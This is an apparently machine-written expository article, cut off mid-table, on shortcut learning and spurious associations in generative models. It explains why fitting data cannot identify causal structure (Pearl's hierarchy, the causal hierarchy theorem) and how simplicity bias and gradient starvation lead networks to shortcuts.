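# Shortcut learning and spurious associations in deep generative models, and why these models ignore causal dependencies

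## What are shortcuts, spurious associations and causal dependencies in a generative model?

A deep generative model is a neural network that learns the distribution of a body of data, such as text, photographs or medical scans, and can then produce new examples of the same kind. Chatbots and image and video generators are built on these models. Training rewards the model for resembling its data, whether or not it represents what causes what. The model may therefore come to rely on associations that hold in the training data but fail elsewhere, which machine-learning researchers call shortcut learning. Much of the early evidence for it came from classifiers, networks that only assign labels, and researchers still dispute how far it applies to generative models.

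### What a generative model learns

Write x for a single example, p(x) for the unknown distribution behind the training data, and q(x) for the distribution that the model represents. Training, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) sets it out, is a search for the parameters that bring q as close to p as possible. The standard measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = E[log p(x) − log q(x)],

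where E is the average over examples drawn from p. The model has no influence on the term log p(x), so shrinking the divergence amounts to raising the average of log q(x), which means making the observed data as probable as possible. The divergence also becomes infinite if q gives zero probability to something that occurs in the data, so training pushes the model to cover everything the data contain. That includes the associations. If nine in ten photographs of cows show grass, then a perfectly trained model puts nine in ten of its cows on grass.

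The main families of model differ in how they make this calculation manageable. An autoregressive language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and multiplies conditional probabilities, q(x) = q(x₁) · q(x₂ | x₁) · q(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on, so it is trained to predict each token from the ones before it. In a variational autoencoder, an encoder network maps each example to a distribution over a few hidden variables, and a decoder network rebuilds the example from them. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to real examples, and it generates by starting from pure noise and removing it gradually. Lu (2026), in *Generative Models*, derives the objectives of variational autoencoders and diffusion models from the same lower bound on log q(x).

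A discriminative classifier has the narrower job of learning p(y | x), the probability of a label y given an input x, and can ignore anything in x that does not help predict the label. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) says that discriminative learning works by "picking any feature that is sufficient to reliably discriminate" on the dataset at hand. A generator has to get the cow, the grass and the sky right together. If it is trained to model x given y, it can also serve as a generative classifier, which chooses the label under which x is most probable. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) argues that classifying this way is safer. Geirhos and colleagues accepted that generating the data forces a network to model every variation in them, but warned that this alone need not help the network under new conditions.

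### Shortcuts and how to detect them

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. In their smallest example, a network learns to tell stars from moons in pictures. In the training images, every star is at the top right or bottom left, and every moon is at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this training set: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. A plain three-layer network learns the location rule. It easily classifies new images with the same layout, but its accuracy drops to chance when the shapes appear in other positions.

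People expect the network to use shape, but nothing in the images marks shape as the right answer. The network is steered towards one rule by its inductive bias, the kind of rule a learning method tends to learn when several fit the data. A convolutional network could not have learned this particular shortcut, because its design makes location hard to use. Shortcuts also differ from overfitting. An overfitted rule fails on new examples from the training distribution, whereas a shortcut works on them, and most benchmarks test only on such examples.

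The failure appears under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. New examples are called in-distribution if they come from the training distribution and out-of-distribution otherwise. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset, which makes the effect easy to measure. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds appeared over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land.

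One hypothetical rule for this dataset uses only the background. Another uses the bird itself but misclassifies one bird in ten. The bird is the core feature, meaning the feature that determines the right answer and keeps doing so when the setting changes. The group shares below follow from the counts that Sagawa and colleagues give, but the accuracies are invented for illustration.

| Group | Share of training images | Background rule | Bird rule |
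|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73% | 100% | 90% |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | 100% | 90% |
| Landbird on water | 4% | 0% | 90% |
| Waterbird on land | 1% | 0% | 90% |
| Average, groups as in training | | 95% | 90% |
| Average, groups equally common | | 50% | 90% |

The background rule is more accurate than the other rule on a test set that resembles the training set, but it does no better than chance when the four groups are equally common. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst, reveals this weakness without any shift in the proportions, because it is 0% for the background rule and 90% for the other. The networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the standard way had a worst-group accuracy between these two, at 60.0%, and an average accuracy of 97.3%, even though they had labelled every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions.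 On celebrity portraits, where the label was hair colour and the associated attribute was gender, the same method gave 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group.

Worst-group accuracy suits classifiers because each answer is right or wrong. To apply it to a generator, researchers also have to decide what a correct output would be for the rare group.

### Spurious associations and causes

A spurious association is a statistical link between two variables that does not come from one causing the other, and so may break when the setting changes. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia well on X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal token visible on the scan, and to base its predictions on that hospital's pneumonia rate. Neither the token nor pneumonia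 causes the other. Both depend on the hospital, which determines which token the staff use and, through the patients it admits, how common pneumonia is. A common cause that makes two variables vary together in this way is called a confounder.

Some of these links exist in the world, and others exist only in the dataset. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) give an example of each. Waterbirds really do spend more time near water, whereas a photographer's signature might just happen to appear only on the waterbird pictures. They also note that many machine-learning papers use "confounder" for the shortcut feature itself (the token, in the hospital case), and they recommend keeping the word for its causal sense.

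*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) offers a more practical criterion: a correlation is spurious if we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture and 90% in another's, the difference is a warning that the correlation between cows and pasture may be spurious. By this criterion, a rule can be fragile even without a confounder. In one of the paper's examples, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. With a noise variance of 10, the best linear prediction of Y puts a weight of 0.91 on X₂ and 0.09 on X₁, because the effect tracks Y more closely than the cause does. The prediction fails if someone sets X₂ to an arbitrary number. Although the link between Y and X₂ is causal, a rule that uses it to predict Y from its effect is still a shortcut.

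Structural causal models make the idea of "setting" a variable exact. Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*, define such a model as a set of equations, one per variable, each of which computes the variable from its direct causes and a noise term. For the hospital case, with hospital H, disease D, token T and scan X, the equations could be

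H = f₁(ε₁), D = f₂(H, ε₂), T = f₃(H, ε₃), X = f₄(D, T, ε₄),

with independent noise terms ε. An intervention, written do(T = t), replaces the equation for T with the constant t and leaves the others alone. It corresponds to taping the same token to every patient, whichever hospital they are in. Suppose that 10% of all scans show pneumonia, but 30% of those from the one hospital that uses this token. Then P(D | T = t) is 30%, while P(D | do(T = t)) is 10%, because T does not appear in the equation for D.

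A counterfactual describes how a particular case would have been different, such as what this patient's scan would have looked like without the token. To compute it, we infer the noise values that are compatible with the actual scan, change the equation for T, and recompute the scan with the same noise.

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts such questions into three levels. The lowest is association, or seeing: a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss, and purchase records are enough to establish this. The second is intervention, or doing, such as what happens if the shop doubles its price. Sales data alone are not enough to answer that, since customers may have faced different conditions when prices rose before. The highest is counterfactuals, or imagining, such as whether it was the aspirin that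 stopped a headache. Information from one level is not enough to answer questions at a higher one. Pearl placed deep learning at the level of association, arguing that a system that optimises some property of the observed data, with no reference to the world outside them, stays at that level whatever the property is. Maximising the average of log q(x) fits that description, and a table in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still lists supervised and unsupervised learning at the observational level.

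The difference between seeing and doing can be used to expose shortcuts. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) reports on ten classifiers for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), trained on data with progressively stronger artificial links between the disease and the X-ray view. A generative model then changed the view of each scan, an intervention do(v). The share of diagnoses that changed as a result rose from 11% for the classifier with no artificial link to 47% for the one with the strongest. Scores on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten classifiers (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so they did not reveal the shortcut. The check depends on the quality of the generator and on causal assumptions that the paper acknowledges are strong.

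### Reproducing an association and replacing a rule

Writing on generative models tends to run together two situations that call for different judgments.

In one of them, the generator accurately reproduces an association in its data. If a model trained on the X-rays above is asked for scans that carry the token, 30% of them will show pneumonia. This matches the hospitals' archives, and a model that returned 10% would be a worse model of the data. The 30% is an error only if the user wanted an intervention, meaning scans as they would look if staff attached the token to everybody. People may object to an accurate association on other grounds, such as fairness, even when the training has worked as intended.

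In the other situation, the model learns a surface rule instead of the rule that produced the data. A language model that has read thousands of worked multiplications might produce answers of the right length with the right last digit without carrying out the multiplication. This is a failure of learning. It appears wherever the two rules give different results, and if the training data contain such cases, the model fits even the training distribution poorly.

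*Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (2026), a paper on generating audio and video together, used a small simulated system to test how the correlation between a nuisance variable and the real cause affects what a model learns. At a correlation of 0.95 or less, longer training (up to 6,000 steps) moved the model towards the causal rule, as it gradually learned from the examples in which the two variables disagreed. At a correlation of exactly 1, longer training moved the model further towards the shortcut. The shortcut was also easier to learn when the nuisance variable had more possible values, with the error on counterfactual tests rising from 0.003 for two values to 0.13 for eight. These results come from one toy system, and the paper presents the threshold as specific to that setting.

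The two situations coincide when the correlation is perfect. Both rules then fit every training example equally well, and more data from the same source cannot separate them. When the correlation is imperfect, more data or longer training may correct a model that has replaced the rule. If the model has instead reproduced an unwanted association, they have no effect or make the reproduction more exact, and the user needs some way to pose the interventional question.

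### The claim that generative models neglect causes

The best-known statement of the problem is in *On the Challenges and Opportunities in Generative AI*, a position paper by Manduchi, Pandey and colleagues (2024). They write that current generative models often neglect the causal dependencies underlying their generative processes, "making them prone to shortcut learning and spurious associations". Komanduri and colleagues similarly write in their survey that most current methods overlook possible causal dependencies in real systems, and that this has made deep learning models prone to shortcuts. Both papers recommend causal generative models, which build a structural causal model into the generator, and expect them to be more robust to distribution shift, fairer and more interpretable.

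These statements are worded more strongly than the cited evidence supports. For their statement, Manduchi and colleagues cite *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) and *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), which both tested classifiers that label pairs of sentences. Komanduri and colleagues cite only Arjovsky and colleagues, who also studied label prediction. None of the three studies examined a model that generates text or images.

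The gap matters because part of the standard explanation for shortcuts is specific to classifiers, which may stop at the first feature that suffices. A generator is penalized for every part of x that it gets wrong, so the explanation does not automatically apply to it. There is reason to think that some of it does, because each step of an autoregressive language model predicts one token from a context, which is formally classification with a very large set of labels. When that token is the answer to a question, the model can rely on the same kinds of shortcuts as a classifier. However, a model that neglects causes does not necessarily take shortcuts. It can still match its data in every detail, including rare groups, and so reproduce the associations in the data without substituting a shortcut for the intended rule.

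## Why does fitting the data not reveal what causes what?

A model can match its data in every detail and still give wrong answers about interventions, because different causal structures can produce exactly the same data. Training only compares the model with the data, so it cannot determine which structure is correct.

### What the training loss measures

Let each example be a pair (a, b), such as the animal and the background in a photograph. Maximum-likelihood training on N examples looks for the model q that minimises

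L(q) = −(1/N) Σ log₂ q(aᵢ, bᵢ),

which is the average number of bits needed to encode an example using the model's probabilities. The loss depends on the model only through the probability that it gives to each whole pair, and the chain rule of probability offers two ways to compute that number:

q(a, b) = q(a) · q(b | a) = q(b) · q(a | b).

One generator may draw an animal and then a background to go with it, while another draws the background first. If the two define the same distribution, they get the same loss on every dataset. The same holds for any number of variables in any order, so a model's generation order is a computational choice and need not follow the order of causes.

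Language models predict tokens in the order of the text, which often puts an effect before its cause, as in "The street was wet because it had rained". Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, prove that the ideal loss on a text is the same whether a model predicts it forwards, backwards or in any fixed shuffled order. They then trained 27 small language models on twenty years of neuroscience papers. The forward and backward models nearly agreed, with scores on individual texts correlated above 0.99, though the forward models did slightly better and their advantage grew with size. The models trained on shuffled text did much worse. Luo and colleagues trace these gaps to the networks' attention, which is biased towards tokens at certain distances. How easily a model learns an order therefore depends on the network and the text, and does not identify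 causes.

Engineers call these systems "causal" language models, but the word only means that the network cannot use later tokens when it predicts the next one. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) shows that a corpus and its reversal pose the same training problem, up to technical conditions on how the text is split into tokens. It concludes that the objective does not account for the direction of language and reasoning, which goes further than the proof does. English read backwards is statistically unlike English, and a model that fits English well will give the reversed text a very low probability, so it does learn the asymmetries in the data. However, the loss does not reward getting the causal direction right. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

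Diffusion models have the same problem. An image diffusion model works on all the pixels at once, and its steps go from noisy to clean rather than from cause to effect. Some text diffusion models learn to fill in hidden tokens. *The Factorization Curse* (2024), a paper on the order in which language models predict tokens, shows that the training objective for these models is the same as averaging the log-probabilities over all token orders. With two tokens, the orders "a then b" and "b then a" each get half the weight.

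### Three causal stories for one table

Suppose that a collection of 1,000 photographs contains these combinations:

| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 450 | 50 |
| Camel | 50 | 450 |

Perhaps the animal causes the background, because farmers plant grass wherever they keep cows. In a structural causal model of this, a coin toss determines the animal, and the background is then grass with probability 0.9 for a cow and 0.1 for a camel.

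Perhaps the background affects which animal appears, because farmers put cows where grass already grows. In that case, the background is grass or sand with equal probability, and the animal is a cow with probability 0.9 on grass and 0.1 on sand.

The region could also cause both the animal and the background. Half of the photographs come from a wet region, where 94.7% of the animals are cows, 94.7% of the backgrounds are grass, and the two are otherwise unrelated. The other half come from a dry region, where the same percentages apply to camels and sand. The probability of a cow on grass is then ½ (0.947² + 0.053²), which is 0.45 again.

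All three stories give the four cells the probabilities 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45. Their loss is therefore the same:

−(0.9 · log₂ 0.45 + 0.1 · log₂ 0.05) = 1.469 bits per photograph.

Of this, 1 bit is for the animal and 0.469 bits are for the background once the animal is known. No model can use fewer bits on this table, and the tie would remain even with a million more photographs from the same source.

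The stories imply different results when someone intervenes. The intervention do(cow) puts a cow in every scene, whichever animal would have been there. If the animal causes the background, farmers respond by sowing grass, and 90% of the pictures show it. If the background or the region came first, the ground doesn't change, and 50% show grass. The intervention do(grass) separates the stories in a different way.

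| Causal story | Loss on the photographs | Grass under do(cow) | Cows under do(grass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal causes background | 1.469 bits | 90% | 50% |
| Background causes animal | 1.469 bits | 50% | 90% |
| Region causes both | 1.469 bits | 50% | 50% |

A generator that has learned P(grass | cow) from these photographs gives the right answer for do(cow) if the animal causes the background, but not otherwise. *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an example using celebrity portraits in which everyone with a moustache was male. CausalGAN, an image generator with a built-in causal graph, produced only men when conditioned on a moustache, but both men and women when the researchers intervened on the moustache.

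The difference also shows up in the loss once conditions change. Suppose that the region causes both, and that traders start moving animals around at random, so that backgrounds become independent of animals. The trained model still gives probability 0.9 to the usual background and 0.1 to the unusual one, but each now occurs half the time. Its loss on the background is

−½ log₂ 0.9 − ½ log₂ 0.1 = 1.737 bits,

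against 1 bit for a model that treats the background as a coin toss. Training could not have favoured the coin-toss model, which also needs 1 bit on the original photographs, where the trained model needs only 0.469. Yet if the animal had caused the background, moving the animals would have left the table as it was, and the trained model would have lost nothing. Whether the learned association helps or harms depends on the causal story, and the photographs do not settle that.

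### When the common cause is on record

If each photograph carries a label r for its region, and the region really is the common cause, then we can work out the effect of an intervention without staging any pictures. The adjustment formula is

P(b | do(a)) = Σᵣ P(b | a, r) · P(r).

The ordinary conditional probability differs from the formula only in using P(r | a) instead of P(r). Most cow photographs come from the wet region, so P(grass | cow) is 0.947 · 0.947 + 0.053 · 0.053 = 0.90. If someone places the cow by hand, its presence is no evidence about the region, so the formula weights each region by its share of the whole collection, and the result is 0.947 · 0.5 + 0.053 · 0.5 = 0.50.

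Adjusting for how doctors chose whom to treat can reverse a conclusion about whether a drug helps. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Only resistant patients develop high blood pressure, and doctors usually give the drug to people with that symptom. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest. In the records, 74% of patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. But only 25% of all patients would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40% if nobody did. Adjusting for blood pressure recovers the 25% and 40% figures from the records, because nothing else that affects survival influences the doctors' choice.

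To use the formula, we must already know something about the causes, in particular that the action does not affect the variable we adjust for. Suppose that keeping cows leads people to irrigate a district, and irrigation then makes grass grow. Animal, region and background can have the same joint distribution as before, but the right answer for do(cow) is now 90%, and adjusting for the region would wrongly give 50%. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a pair of models like this, with the arrows running from X through Z to Y in one and from Y through Z to X in the other. Both models have the same observable probabilities and conditional independences, but they imply different effects of X on Y.

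If nobody recorded the region, we cannot calculate the sum, because we know neither P(b | a, r) nor P(r). Suppose the animal can also influence the background. The 500 cow photographs show which backgrounds go with cows in the places where cows already live. The other 500 photographs show camels, so we don't know what the backgrounds in those scenes would have been with a cow. The answer for do(cow) could be anything from 45%, if none of those scenes would have had grass, to 95%, if all of them would. Knowing the causal graph is not enough to determine the answer here. Bareinboim and colleagues describe two models with the same graph, the same hidden confounder and the same observational data, in which the probability of the outcome under intervention is 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other.

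### How general the problem is

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such ties are the normal case. Their causal hierarchy theorem concerns three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. For a given structural causal model, a level "collapses" to a lower one if every model that agrees with the given model on the lower level also agrees with it on the higher one. The theorem shows that the models for which any collapse occurs have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them. It assumes only that there are finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, and no causal loops.

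The result is stronger for association and intervention, where the collapse never happens. If the variables depend on each other at all, we can build another model that fits the same data, in which none of them affects any other and one hidden variable produces all the correlations, like the region in the cow example. If the variables are independent, the other model can contain an effect that doesn't show up in the data. In one of the paper's examples, treatment and recovery look like two unrelated coin tosses. In one model that fits these data, the treatment does nothing, and in another, treating everybody would raise the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4.

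The theorem implies that observational data leave some causal questions open, though not necessarily all, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general ban on causal inference. With further assumptions, researchers can often recover parts of the causal graph from observational data alone. One common assumption, faithfulness, rules out independences that arise only because two effects cancel exactly. But with only two correlated variables, such as the animal and the background, faithfulness does not determine the direction of causation.

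A larger network does not remove the limit either. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) study neural causal models, in which a separate neural network computes each variable from its direct causes and random noise. They prove that these models are expressive enough to match any structural causal model on all three levels, but that the hierarchy theorem still applies. Even a neural causal model that fits the observational data perfectly is almost never guaranteed to give the right answers about interventions, because other weights would fit the data equally well and give different answers.

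Outside knowledge of the causal graph does help, including which variables share hidden causes. Given this graph, Xia and colleagues train two copies of the model. Both have to fit the data, but one makes the effect in question as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible. If the two answers match, the graph and the data together determine the effect. If they differ, the gap between them shows how much the graph and the data leave undetermined. For the cow table, if the region is unrecorded and the animal is allowed its own influence, an ideal version of this search would end at 95% and 45%.

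These results take for granted that we know what the variables are. Photographs arrive as pixels, with no column for "animal" or "background", and a generator has to find such factors for itself. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, examine whether it can. A representation is disentangled if changing one real factor changes only one of its coordinates. Suppose that two independent factors z₁ and z₂, say the size of the animal and the brightness of the light, both follow a standard normal distribution. Now define

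u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

These are also independent and standard normal. A decoder that first converts u back to z produces the same images with the same probabilities, so the images provide no evidence for z over u. But changing u₁ changes both size and brightness. Locatello and colleagues prove that for any two or more independent factors with a probability density there are infinitely many such re-mixings, even when the distribution lacks the symmetry of this example. The theorem covers only independent factors, though they expect a similar result for dependent ones.

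They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and tuning settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels for the true factors. A later paper, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), points out that the theorem holds even with infinite data, but that real data may have structure that suits a model's inductive bias. A model may therefore find the right factors in practice, but only with the help of its inductive bias, because the likelihood alone cannot identify them.

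### Data that can break the tie

These limits apply to passive observations from a single source, and other kinds of data narrow the options. The most direct remedy for the cow table is to stage photographs. A hundred scenes under do(cow) would reliably distinguish 90% grass from 50%, and another hundred under do(grass) would separate the two remaining stories.

Natural differences between places can serve the same purpose. Imagine a second country where 80% of the animals are cows. If the animal causes the background and nothing else differs, 90% of the cows still stand on grass, but the share of cows among the grass photographs rises from 90% to 97%. If instead the background causes the animal, and 80% of the backgrounds in the second country are grass, the share of cows among the grass photographs stays at 90%, while the share of cows on grass rises to 97%. The percentage that stays constant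 therefore indicates which is the cause, provided that only one mechanism differs between the countries and the photographs are labeled by country. If an engineer pools them without labels, the model fits the mixture. Even when the data distinguish between two rules, a network may learn the easier one.

Komanduri and colleagues sort methods for learning causal factors by whether they need observational, interventional or counterfactual data. Those that use only observational data need additional assumptions about how the data were generated.

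Text is a special case because people write about experiments. A language model is still trained passively, by predicting tokens, but a sentence reporting that patients in a randomised trial did worse on a drug answers an interventional question. The hierarchy theorem does not rule out learning such answers, because it concerns data that contain only observations of the system in question. Xia and colleagues quote a version of Pearl's claim about deep learning that allows for this exception, since he limits it to systems that use only associational data and have no causal model.

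The neuroscience models of Luo and colleagues show that this source of knowledge is real. Luo and colleagues tested them on BrainBench, a set of questions written by neuroscientists in which a model has to tell the original result of an experiment from a subtly altered version. Earlier work had found that models of this size, trained on the same papers, matched or exceeded human experts. This result is limited, because a model might recognise a plausible finding from regularities in how such papers read, without being able to work out the effect of an untried intervention. But it does mean that a model trained only to predict text may have seen more than correlations.

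### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) reply differently in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asking what must be true of an agent that keeps making good decisions when its environment changes. They measure decision quality by regret, which is how far the agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible. The changes are interventions on single variables, such as fixing, shifting or flipping a value, and random mixtures of these interventions. The agent is told which change has occurred but cannot retrain.

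Their main theorem is that if the agent's regret is zero under all such changes, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that influence the reward, including those the agent never observes. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions under these changes.

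The cow table illustrates the reconstruction. Suppose an agent can buy a bet for 70 points that pays 100 if the background is grass. We tell it that someone puts a cow in the scene with probability p and a camel otherwise. If the animal causes the background, the probability of grass is 0.1 + 0.8p, so a perfect agent starts to accept the bet once p passes 0.75. If the background or the region came first, the probability stays at 50% and a perfect agent always refuses. Whether and where the agent switches therefore shows which kind of causal story its decisions fit. Richens and Everitt use many such switching points in their proof to recover the whole model. In simulations with 1,000 randomly generated environments, they confirmed that the recovered graphs became less accurate as the permitted regret increased.

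The theorem holds for any training method and architecture. It assumes that the agent's decision does not itself change the environment, that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves, and that the environment is not one of a negligible set of finely balanced exceptions. It also requires the agent to be robust to interventions on every relevant variable, which is by far the most demanding condition. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent with narrower robustness would have learned part of the causal model, but they do not prove it. The theorem establishes that the agent's policy contains the same information as a causal model, in the sense that someone who could query the policy under every change could work out the model. It does not show how the agent stores that information.

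Training a model only to imitate data does not establish the premise of Richens and Everitt's theorem. A low loss on the cow photographs guarantees good predictions for more photographs of the same kind, but not a good bet under do(cow). The theorem also does not show that training will produce robustness. Richens and Everitt state that an agent cannot learn a causal model, and so cannot generalise in this way, if its training data do not identify one. Their result therefore supports the hierarchy theorem, because when the data fit several causal models that require different decisions, no training method can guarantee good decisions under all of them.

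Later theorems relax some of the conditions but still concern agents that act well. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent which can reach a wide enough range of goals in a fixed environment must have learned to predict how that environment responds to its actions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this to agents that see only part of their environment and to less general agents. Each theorem assumes that the agent succeeds at many tasks, which a model that only reproduces recorded behaviour need not do.

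An imitator could still be robust. A language model that reads a description of an intervention and predicts its outcome is in much the same position as the agent that is told about a change. If its predictions were correct across all the relevant interventions, Richens and Everitt's argument would apply to it, even though nobody trained it to act. Its training loss cannot show that they are all correct, because the loss measures their accuracy only for interventions whose outcomes appear in the training text.

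## Why does training settle on a shortcut when a better rule is available?

A network may fail to learn the better rule even when the training data favour it. Gradient descent, the standard training method, starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, without comparing all the rules the network could represent. The outcome therefore depends on both how quickly the network can use a feature and how accurate that feature is. Most of the evidence comes from small networks and synthetic data, where researchers know the better rule because they built it in. Sequence generators have an additional problem that comes from learning to predict one token at a time.

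### The bias towards simple features

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines the simplicity of a feature by how many pieces a classifier's boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. If one class has positive values and the other has negative values, the boundary needs one piece. If the classes alternate in seven bands, it needs six. Simplicity bias is the tendency to learn features with simple boundaries even when more complex features are just as informative.

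In one experiment, every image showed a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. The photographs alone were enough for 95.4% accuracy, but four standard image networks trained on the combined pictures used only the digits. Randomly swapping the photographs between the classes barely changed the networks' outputs, whereas swapping the digits scrambled them.

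That choice doesn't reduce accuracy while the digits stay reliable, but in another experiment, relying on a simple feature did. Shah and colleagues gave small networks one simple feature that could classify 95% of examples correctly, along with 49 seven-band features that could each classify all of them. The networks reached 100% accuracy on new examples without the simple feature, but with it they ignored the other 49 and reached about 95%. An extensive search over training settings did not help. Accuracy on the training examples was between 98% and 99.9%, which is higher than the simple feature can explain, so the networks had apparently memorised most of the examples it gets wrong.

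Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for networks with one hidden layer, but only conjecture that it holds more widely. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because researchers lacked a general definition of a feature. They provide a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer.

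### How a fitted shortcut uses up the gradient

The usual loss for a classifier is −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the right label. Suppose a model distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds by taking a weighted sum of two features and turning it into a probability with a sigmoid function. The background feature is +1 for water and −1 for land, and the bird feature is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. Differentiating the loss shows that each image raises the weight on the bird feature in proportion to 1 − p. An image that the model already classifies correctly with high confidence therefore adds almost nothing to that weight, even if the model used only the background to classify it.

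In an example set of 1,000 images, 950 show the usual background and 50 are exceptions. The table shows the sums of 1 − p at three points in an idealised training run.

| Stage | p on usual images | Their total push | p on exceptions | Their total push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 50% | 475 | 50% | 25 |
| Background fitted | 95% | 47.5 | 5% | 47.5 |
| Exceptions memorised | 99% | 9.5 | 99% | 0.5 |

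Once the model has fitted the background, the gradient from the usual images falls to a tenth of its initial value. The gradient from the exceptions still increases the weight on the bird feature, so a model with only these two weights would slowly learn to use it. A large network can instead memorise the 50 exceptions from incidental details, which leaves almost no gradient. This would explain how the networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds could label every training image correctly and still do badly on new images of waterbirds on land.

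*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki and colleagues proved that, in an idealised, very wide network with two interacting features, strengthening the dominant feature reduces the network's response to the weaker one even at the end of training.

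Pezeshki and colleagues also trained a network on two classes of points that no straight line could separate, and it learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they moved the classes slightly apart, so that a straight line just fitted between them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and standard regularisation methods did not restore the curved boundary, but a penalty on the size of the network's outputs did. They note that starvation can also be useful, because ignoring weaker features may prevent overfitting if the dominant one stays reliable.

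This explanation applies to models trained only to predict labels. A generative classifier also has to predict the bird's pixels, so its gradients may not fade in the same way.

### Predictive features and available features

Simplicity is only one reason a network may learn a feature early. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, the probability that it gives the right label when used alone, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They raised availability by amplifying a feature's signal, or lowered it by passing the feature through several layers of nonlinear transformation.

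When two features are correlated, even the optimal classifier makes some use of the less predictive one. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured shortcut bias as a network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the optimal classifier. When the core feature had 90% predictivity and the shortcut had 85%, networks relied too heavily on the shortcut if its signal was 64 times stronger than the core feature's. Deeper networks had a larger bias. Linear models had little bias, but adding a single nonlinear hidden layer produced it.

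The same thing happened with pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where the colours indicated the class and the size of each shape set its availability. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too much on the larger shape even when the smaller one was more predictive. This may be why networks often use backgrounds, which usually cover more pixels than the object in front. Availability helps determine which feature a network fits first, and gradient starvation explains why it may not learn the others afterwards.

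### The missing first step in the path-star task

Language models usually learn by teacher forcing, which means that they predict each token from the true preceding tokens instead of their own output. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task to show how this can prevent a model from learning to plan. In a path-star graph, several arms of equal length run outwards from a start node. The prompt lists the connections in random order, followed by the start and a goal at the end of one arm, and the model has to write out the path between them. Here is a small example with two arms:

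12 → 31 → 7 → 44 → 20

12 → 5 → 63 → 18 → 9

If the goal is 20, the task is easy to solve backwards. Only 44 leads to 20, only 7 leads to 44, and only 31 leads to 7, so the path must begin with 31. During training, however, the model sees the correct path up to the node that it has to predict:

| Node to predict | Path revealed so far | Connections from the last node | What is enough to predict it |
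|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 12 | 12 → 31 and 12 → 5 | Tracing the arm back from 20 |
| 7 | 12, 31 | 31 → 7 | Looking up one connection |
| 44 | 12, 31, 7 | 7 → 44 | Looking up one connection |
| 20 | 12, 31, 7, 44 | 44 → 20 | Looking up one connection |

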